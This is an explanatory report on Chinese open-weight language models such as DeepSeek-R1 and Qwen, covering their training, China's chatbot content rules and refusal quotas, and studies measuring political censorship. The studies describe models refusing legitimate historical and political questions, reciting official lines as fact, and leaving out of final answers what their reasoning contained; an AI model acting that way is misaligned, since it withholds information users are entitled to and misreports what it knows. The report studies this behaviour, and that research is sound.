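# Chinese open-weight AI models: American-like assistant values and domestic political censorship

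## What these models are and how a chatbot gets its values

Chinese open-weight AI models are language models that companies in China build and publish as files anyone can download, run and alter. The best known are DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. They answer most moral and personal questions much as American chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do. On certain political subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, Taiwan's status and Xi Jinping's leadership, they tend to refuse to answer or to repeat the Chinese government's position.

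DeepSeek-R1, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in early 2025, shows both habits. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working in a separate block of text before it answers. It normally produces some reasoning and then a coherent reply to ordinary questions, including moral dilemmas. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that when R1 was asked to "discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square", it left the reasoning block empty and began its reply, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 again skipped the reasoning but did answer, calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times".

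The Taiwan reply is an official-line answer, meaning one that does not refuse but gives the government's position as fact. It is much the commoner form in R1. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that set off R1's censorship, and 97.3% of them drew a stock positive answer of this sort, against 2.7% that drew an open refusal. (They kept only prompts that R1 censored, so the figures describe the form censorship takes and not how often it happens.)

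The split is less clean than the two transcripts suggest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a long study of R1's reasoning, posed moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, and in Chinese R1 sometimes appealed to Chinese policy. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how acceptable DeepSeek, Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok rated a behaviour. On Mandarin dilemmas between individuals, DeepSeek was slightly more lenient than the others (an average of 2.12 against 1.79). That gap nearly vanished in a second study. On Mandarin dilemmas about institutions, DeepSeek was stricter (2.36 against 2.84), and the gap was much smaller in English. The paper's preferred explanation is content moderation in the Mandarin training. If so, political censorship also affects DeepSeek's answers to some questions that look purely moral.

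### The model families and their reach

Much of the published research still concerns R1, which DeepSeek has long since replaced. The company released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026), the model has 552 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), of which only 8 to 16 billion are active at any moment. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) listed a revised version in October.

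Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small version, came out in August and gained likes faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. It unveiled Kimi K3 at a Shanghai conference in July (Lim and Wen, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, 2026) and has since released K3.1 Pro. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes GLM and released GLM-5.3 on 4 September (Interconnects, *Artifacts Hub*). MiniMax released M4, the newest of these models, shortly before 5 December. M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both score 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (凤凰网, *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上*, 2026).

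Censorship did not hold Chinese models back, though China watchers expected it to when Baidu launched its Ernie Bot in 2023, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Qwen, and American models had 723 million. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Chinese models made up 41% of all Hugging Face downloads.

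Other counts are higher. Hugging Face credited Qwen with more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* also gives a figure of 3 billion and names Airbnb and Uber among Qwen's users. Lambert and Brand's total is probably lower because it leaves out several kinds of model. Download counts are only a rough guide to how much a model is used. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one.

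Usage figures show the same pattern. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

The models that people build on top of these matter at least as much for the question of values. A developer who adapts Qwen for legal work or customer service starts from Qwen's weights, with whatever Alibaba's training left in them. Hugging Face counts over 170,000 such derivatives of Qwen, and the Qwen team claims more than 300,000. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that 49.3% of the 1,845 models published by South Korean accounts between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models. Most of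 the open models above 100 billion parameters from the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the financial news site 华尔街见闻.

### Where values can enter

A language model's values come from training, which happens in stages. Developers can see what goes into the model more clearly at some stages than at others.

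**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text, with trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, code and forum threads. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the collection. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any style but does not yet behave as an assistant. The model picks up values at this stage as patterns in the text. For example, by learning to predict how advice columns usually end, it also learns what they usually recommend.

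In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) offers a possible example. He gave three American models personal dilemmas framed for users in ten countries. The models favored individual choice on marriage and women's careers much more than surveys of those countries would predict, but they advised deference on whether to challenge a manager. He suspects this deference came from the tone of human-resources guides and management forums in the training text, but that is a guess that even the developers would find hard to check. A developer can search the training text, remove whole websites and count how much is in Chinese, but it cannot read trillions of words or reliably trace one attitude in the finished model to the pages that produced it. It also cannot always tell which pages another chatbot wrote.

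Everything after this is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. The developer usually begins with **example answers**, pairs of a request and a good reply, and trains the model to predict the reply. This stage is the easiest to inspect because staff can read the examples, and a company that wants a particular sentence about Taiwan can write it into them. But staff can't tell from reading the examples how they will affect answers on other subjects. A few hundred examples about Taiwan might also change the answers about Hong Kong, or about some subject nobody had in mind.

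The next stage uses **rewards**. The model writes several answers to the same request, something scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be an automatic check. For tone and judgement, it is often a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or a language model that applies written principles. Many developers maximise the score minus a penalty, r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Here r is the score of answer y to request x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalises drift from π₀. The developer sees the scores and any written principles, but not why raters preferred some answers or which feature of a high-scoring answer the model picked up.

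People can also overestimate how much a company's written principles shape its model's values. Jeripity Venkata connects Claude's individualist advice with the principles of personal autonomy that Anthropic trains it on. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaned individualist to almost exactly the same degree in his test, so Anthropic's principles can hardly be the full explanation.

**Distillation** can supply training material for any of these stages. A developer sends requests to an existing model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the responses. DeepSeek released smaller models trained this way on the outputs of its own R1. Distillation can also happen between rival companies, and in both directions between China and the United States. Brand and Lambert mention Nvidia's Nemotron as an American model family trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs. When the teacher belongs to another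 company, the student's developer typically gets only the text of the answers and can't inspect the examples, raters or instructions that shaped them. A developer that wanted only help with code may still end up with a student that declines, hedges or gives advice the way the teacher does.

### Open weights and private copies

A model's trained parameters are also called weights, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is a broader term that, as Lim and Wen explain, also covers the code and the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the standard open-source definition requires. Outsiders can therefore question a Chinese model as often as they like and inspect its internal workings, but they cannot look up what went into it. Naseh and colleagues could conclude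 from R1's behaviour only that design choices "during training or alignment" had probably shaped its censorship, so most of the process remains a possible source.

Open weights let researchers distinguish censorship by the model itself from censorship by a service filter, which is software around the model that blocks questions or deletes answers. The two look alike to someone using DeepSeek's own website, which combines the model with a filter. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a filter at work. When asked for Chinese Nobel laureates, the chatbot listed several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as the name of the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo began to appear. The model had evidently started to write the name, and something else removed it. Chinese law puts duties on public chatbot services, and a filter is one way for a company to meet them.

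That filter does not apply when a person downloads the weights and runs them on a private computer, or when an American company hosts them on its own servers. Whatever the model learned in training remains, including the Tiananmen and Taiwan replies, because it is stored in the weights along with the model's grammar and arithmetic. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted in copies run locally, which they believed was the first such case. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). This learned censorship is weight-level censorship, and removing it means changing the weights. Interpretic published an altered Qwen that it says has the censorship removed, as the American company Perplexity had earlier done for R1 with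 R1-1776.

A test through a Chinese company's app and a test on downloaded weights measure different things, so a low rate of censorship in one does not contradict a high rate in the other.

### What observers disagree about

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found American-like values in Chinese models' survey answers. Observers disagree about where these values came from. Some hold that Chinese developers copied them, knowingly or not, by training on the outputs of American chatbots. Others hold that no copying was needed, because developers in both countries train on similar text with similar methods and so produce similar assistants.

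The other dispute is over how deep the political censorship goes. One view is that post-training adds it late, as a thin layer over a model that still holds the suppressed facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) takes this approach and tries to elicit those facts from Qwen3. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* represents the opposing view, that state influence also shapes how a model frames China even when it refuses nothing. Both sides could be partly right in each dispute. A model could get some of its manners from an American teacher model and the rest from shared web data, and it could retain a fact about 1989 while framing everything around that fact as Beijing would.

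## What Chinese content rules require of a chatbot

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the country's main rules for chatbots with six other government bodies in July 2023. The rules are usually called the Interim Measures, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives an English translation.

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Later clauses on discrimination, copyright and privacy are similar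 to European rules.

The article does not mention Tiananmen, Taiwan or Xi Jinping. A company has to decide for itself which answers about 1989 would harm the nation's image, and it has good reason to be cautious.

### Services and published weights

Article 2 applies the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The regulator's April 2023 draft was broader. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it would have put every model through a government safety review and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version dropped both provisions.

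The measures do not mention publishing weights. On a plain reading, they cover DeepSeek's own chatbot in China and a Chinese start-up that downloads Qwen and opens a public chatbot with it. Providing access through an API also counts as a service. The rules do not cover an American company that runs the same weights for American customers, or a person who runs them at home. Uploading the weights to Hugging Face does not by itself appear to count as offering a service to the mainland public.

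The Interim Measures do not require Chinese companies to censor the weights they give to foreigners. Companies do so anyway, mostly because of how they have to test their models.

### The test

In February 2024 a standards committee called TC260 issued TC260-003, which turned the measures' general language into counts and percentages. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) is the English version. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

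Both documents list 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and largely repeat Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by gender, age or religion. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. On discrimination, at least, Chinese regulators want much the same behaviour from a chatbot as American companies do.

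The developer then builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The figures below come from the national standard, and the refusal quotas are the same in the 2024 document.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
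| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 values and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, plus gender, age, occupation and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then retesting it. A developer can therefore write the test questions and train its model to pass them, and the 2024 document also allows it to grade the results.

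The two refusal tests together prevent a developer from passing just by making its model more cautious about politics in general. The model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions (95%) and at most 15 of the 300 permissible ones (5%). Suppose a model refuses 240 forbidden questions (80%) and 15 permissible ones, so that it fails only the first test, and that making it more cautious multiplies the odds of a refusal by the same factor on every question. Raising the refusal rate on forbidden questions from 80% to 95% means raising the odds from 4:1 to 19:1, a factor of 4.75. The same factor raises the odds on permissible questions from 1:19 to 1:4, a refusal rate of 20%. The model would then refuse 60 permissible questions, four times the limit.

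Sampling makes the target even stricter. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions in the long run would pass a test of 300 randomly chosen ones only a little more than half the time. To pass 98% of the time, it would need a long-run refusal rate of about 97%.

The developer therefore has to teach the model to tell forbidden questions from permissible ones, and many of the permissible questions in the third bank resemble forbidden ones. A model that declines whenever someone mentions the Communist Party or modern Chinese history will fail. The model has to answer a question about how China's legislature works and refuse one that invites an attack on the one-party system.

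Official-line answers help with this because they do not count as refusals towards the 5% ceiling and are unlikely to contain any of the 31 risks. They do not help with the forbidden bank, where only a refusal counts. TC260-003 also instructed providers to screen user input to steer the model towards "positive" content. Neither document requires developers to write official-line answers, but the incentive to do so is consistent with Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1 gave such answers far more often than it refused.

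### Registration, and what happens to a model that fails

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", such as a chatbot open to the public. The company tests the model itself or hires someone else to test it. Under AGORA's 2024 text, it then marks each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable and submits a report signed by its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality. It must assess the model again after an important update.

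A company can continue the process after a failed test, but it must explain the failure and either show that another measure works as well or describe how it will meet the requirement later. The report then concludes that the model meets the requirements "partially". The document does not specify what the regulator should do with such a report, which leaves officials considerable discretion.

Once a service is running, Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter. Regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the company refuses or the case is serious. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues) mentions two AI sites that the authorities reportedly ordered to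 close in July 2023 for not meeting the legal requirements. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba won approval and opened their first public chatbots the next month, and by 2024 there were 188 approved providers.

CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. The quotas are better evidence of what developers aim for than of what their models achieve.

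### Filters around the model

A company can comply through the software around the model or through the model itself. Ablove and colleagues studied the surrounding software and presented their work at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship and put each one to five chatbot services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They ran the full set of 240 prompts five times in March 2025. They also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the service and the browser, which let them see text that never appeared on the screen.

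| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input (89%) |

Input blocking happens before the model writes anything. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question this way, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, in both simplified and traditional Chinese. The researchers could trace every input block to particular words or combinations of words, much as with older Chinese keyword censorship.

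Some services also block requests at the web search stage, before they start an answer. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before it fetched any results. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped after sending the results to the user's computer but before starting the answer, which leaked the links.

At the output stage, a filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Blocking here was much less predictable, and only 29 of 349 questions blocked at this stage had the same outcome in every run. The model words its answer differently each time, and blocking depends on the wording. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model named Xi Jinping and described him as president, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. With Qwen and DeepSeek, nearly the whole answer had usually reached the user's computer before the filter blocked it.

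An output block shows that training had not stopped the model from writing the text, but it does not show that the text was critical. Qwen's sentence about Xi, for example, could have come from an encyclopedia. Doubao's low count is also hard to interpret because its model may have declined or softened many answers by itself, which the study did not set out to measure.

The researchers saw the same consistent input blocking outside China, when they connected from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

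### Why companies also train the weights

A provider cannot pass the official test with a filter alone. The 2024 document and the national standard both define model-generated content as "original content that is directly output by the model" before any other processing. If the model writes a forbidden answer and a filter deletes it, the answer still counts against the 90% pass mark. The national standard also moved the refusal rule from the chapter on service measures to the chapter on the model.

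The standard also affects foreign users, because the question banks must now cover every language the service supports, and it names English as an example. A developer that once tested mainly in Chinese has a new reason to train refusals in English. This change cannot explain R1's censorship in English, because R1 came out months before the standard.

The standard recommends "safety fine-tuning" on example answers, which is ordinary post-training, but it also covers earlier stages of training. Developers may not use a source of training text if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", and they must filter the text they do use. The 2024 document also barred any material that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Following these requirements closely would affect what information a base model contains before it is trained to refuse requests.

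None of this stops a company from making a second, uncensored version for export. Cost is the most likely reason that companies don't. A second version would need its own post-training and testing, and people in China could download it too. Another likely reason is demand from Chinese customers. TC260-003 required anyone building a public service on another firm's model to choose one already filed with the authorities, so an unfiled model was of little use to them. (The national standard omits this requirement.) These are inferences from the rules, and no company has given these reasons for its choice.

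Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, thinks officials tolerate open releases partly because the models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights" (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). If he is right, a company that published an uncensored model would risk its freedom to publish.

Some Chinese scholars see influence abroad as an advantage of open weights. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. This is one professor's argument about standards, so it is weak evidence that anyone censors exported models to change foreign opinion.

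### Will Beijing restrict open releases?

Open weights suit China's position, even though its government is so concerned with control and nobody can recall a file once it is public. Cheung and Wang point to China's shortage of computing power, which makes outside developers' improvements valuable, and to Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to published models. Government and military users can also run open models offline on classified data. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers for revenue, and that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and intends to keep publishing its weights.

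Officials began to consider limits in 2026. At a May roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open models, frontier models would face security review and export controls, and the most sensitive models would generally stay closed. In the following weeks, the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models, including open ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to three unnamed sources cited in the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The article added that any limits might apply only to future models.

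On 17 July Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers thought this settled the matter. Webster disagrees, because the same speech called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and he thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with control. Cheung and Wang believe it is moving towards a tiered approach, though they concede that the idea had so far come from scholars and state media, not legislation.

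Political speech plays a small part in this debate. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents with private chatbots would prompt a ban. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to go through platforms that check identities and monitor users, and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a biological threat is more likely to prompt one.

The October proposal fits that reading. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that on the 16th, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies that would face export bans or restrictions. Twenty-three of them involve AI, including large language models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict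 exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The draft also requires companies to register certain exports in advance, even before the list is final.

According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, China's technology export controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Publishing or licensing the model itself, however, counts as a transfer of technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) summarises the account's post. The account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some recently released models and some it still expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

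## How the models answer politically sensitive questions

Before DeepSeek-R1 came out, and for some weeks afterwards, many people who followed Chinese AI thought that only the hosted chatbots were censored and that the downloaded models would discuss Tiananmen or Xi Jinping freely.

Some evidence suggests that the models censor less when run locally than on their companies' websites. In January 2025 a blogger ran DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5 on his laptop and asked each whether any politically significant event had happened in China in 1989 and whether Xi was a good president. Both models answered both questions. On the companies' own sites, DeepSeek declined both, while Qwen answered the first and returned an error message for the second. Fortune (2025) described a similar contrast for R1. DeepSeek's website displayed paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim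 minority in the Xinjiang region, then abruptly replaced them with a stock message. The small versions of R1 that people ran at home censored far less consistently.

The full R1 model is too large for a consumer laptop, so people instead ran one of the six smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. Naseh and colleagues gave these six models the prompts that R1 censors, and none censored more than 0.3% of them. Someone who tested one at home could therefore honestly report that "DeepSeek" had no political restrictions.

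Some other models already censored their answers when run privately. Lin (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 on his own machine and found about 95 questions that it reliably refused in English. The model also gave answers that followed the Chinese government's position. Asked about Taiwan's political status, it replied that Taiwan "has never been a country", but when told "Tell me about Taiwan", it described an island that has governed itself since 1949. Asked the same question about the Uyghurs three times, it defended government policy in two different ways and refused once. Lin published these results in June 2024, so Naseh and colleagues were mistaken in thinking that R1 was the first model to censor when run privately.

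ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared answers from four Chinese models on Hugging Face with answers from the same companies' platforms in China. Qwen and Baichuan gave different answers in the two places, but DeepSeek followed the Party line in both. Even in the blogger's test, a European cloud company's copy of DeepSeek refused to answer the question about 1989 and answered the one about Xi in Chinese that resembled a state news report.

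R1's fame made it much more widely known that a model can censor its answers even when run locally. By February 2025, TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally* was correcting the opposite belief, citing an investigation by Wired. In Wired's local copy, the model's visible reasoning included a note to "avoid mentioning" events such as the Cultural Revolution. Where a model is hosted can still affect its answers, however. Takshashila Institution's *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026) put politically sensitive questions to GLM 5.2 through Z.ai's own chat and through a host outside China, and found a stark difference between the two.

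### What R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 censors but American models answer. The one existing collection they found had 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of them because many were harmful requests that merely had a Chinese setting.

The researchers therefore built their own set of questions. They started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, an independent news site, and drew from them 96 categories of people, events and subjects. GPT-4o wrote questions for each category, and the researchers searched large Twitter and Reddit collections for questions that people had posted. They removed any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept only those it censored. This left about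 10,030 questions, nine-tenths of them from Twitter and Reddit.

To estimate how often R1 censors, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in total, and kept the ones R1 answered. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 66.67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation that led to mass famine. The Dalai Lama was also among the lowest, at 76.67%. The categories came from an archive of censored articles, so these rates are weak evidence of how R1 handles an ordinary question on, for example, Chinese tax law.

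When the 10,030 prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The English figure is 100% by construction, so it can't be compared. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have put more work into training the censorship in some languages than in others.

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, gave a stock positive answer to 12.92% of the same prompts and refused 0.48%, mostly questions about the Tiananmen massacre. The researchers had picked the prompts because R1 failed on them, which makes V3 look somewhat better by comparison. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 100% for R1 to 13.4% for V3. The gap suggests that much of R1's censorship in English came from something DeepSeek did between the two models, which were released only a month apart.

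### Reasoning and final answers

Researchers can also check whether R1's reply leaves out anything that appears in its reasoning. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from the same China Digital Times archive and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China. They used DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025.

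Only 12 topics produced no answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's words. Legal institutions, politics and history had the most such cases. There were none in technology or the environment, or among 20 comparison topics such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

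These figures differ sharply from the near-total censorship in the other study, although both studies used the same model and archive. The high rates in the earlier study came from the full R1, and the distilled versions censored almost nothing. This rules out Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the difference arose because the earlier team had tested distilled versions with stricter moderation. The studies' definitions of censorship explain more of the difference. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as censored only if it was missing or left out every word of the topic. An answer that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China contains the word "Taiwan", so it would not count as censored. Their request for a comment was also milder than many questions people post on Reddit.

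To find subtler omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers lacked words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" that appeared in V3's, and more often contained words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. This evidence is weaker than the count of 72. V3 received the reasoning without the question, so it may sometimes have reviewed the text instead of answering, which would produce words like "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" even if R1 had censored nothing. V3 also censors a little. And because the researchers tested a hosted service, some of the gaps could come from DeepSeek's filter, as the error messages almost certainly did.

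### Chinese and American models on the same questions

Pan and Xu (2026) made the broadest academic comparison in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They put these questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually 100 times each.

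In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM, an early model from the makers of GLM, 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

The results on accuracy were less uniform. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the main parts of the correct answer. The rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, some avoided it, and others were made up. For example, one Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A model with little information about Liu could make the same mistake, so an inaccurate answer is weaker evidence of censorship than a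 refusal.

Pan and Xu considered explanations other than government rules for the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese internet text has been censored for decades, so models trained on it might lack the facts. The gap should then appear mostly in Chinese. Every model did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese developers might also have had less money or different customers. The gap should then appear on milder subjects too, but it was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions.

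The paper says that its study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. It could rule out the other explanations only as complete accounts of the censorship. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least, which fits the idea that regulation matters. But it also came out of a university, which could explain its openness just as well. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the study mostly describes an older generation.

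### From one release to the next

A result for one model can go out of date within months, even when the name barely changes. SpeechMap, a project by the pseudonymous developer xlr8harder, tested successive models with 50 sensitive questions about China in English, Chinese and Finnish. An AI model sorted each response as complete, evasive or a denial. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 52% for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 to 30% for the original R1 in January 2025. It was 2%, or one answer, for R1-0528, an update released that May.

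Most of the remaining answers were evasive, and cruder than before. The first R1 tended to leave out facts or dismiss criticism as bias, but usually engaged with the question at some length. R1-0528 recited slogans, for example that under Xi's leadership China is "jointly realizing the Chinese dream". It did this even on foreign subjects. When China Media Project asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, the model replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States, though it answered in detail when asked in English.

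xlr8harder called R1-0528 "the most censored DeepSeek model yet for criticism of the Chinese government", as *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* reported. On the 50 China questions, however, the tightening was confined to Chinese, and the English answers were slightly more open than the original R1's. Territorial claims were an exception. Both versions insisted in English that Arunachal Pradesh, a state in India, had been part of China since ancient times.

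China Media Project links the change to DeepSeek's success. The company's founder met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi in February. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting its models. Officials who planned to use the model would have had reason to want it politically safe. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has documented an instruction to the company.

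### Refusals and official-line answers in late 2026

The German company Aleph Alpha published a much larger test on 28 September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, says that the company put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. An automated grader rated only 17% to 41% of answers as balanced, depending on the model. The rest repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or refused to answer. Most answers to general questions not about China were balanced, but when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly even-handed description of America and ended by defending China's management of the internet.

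Aleph Alpha sells AI to European governments and companies as an alternative to foreign systems, so it gains when Chinese models look bad. But it published its method and sample answers, so others can check them.

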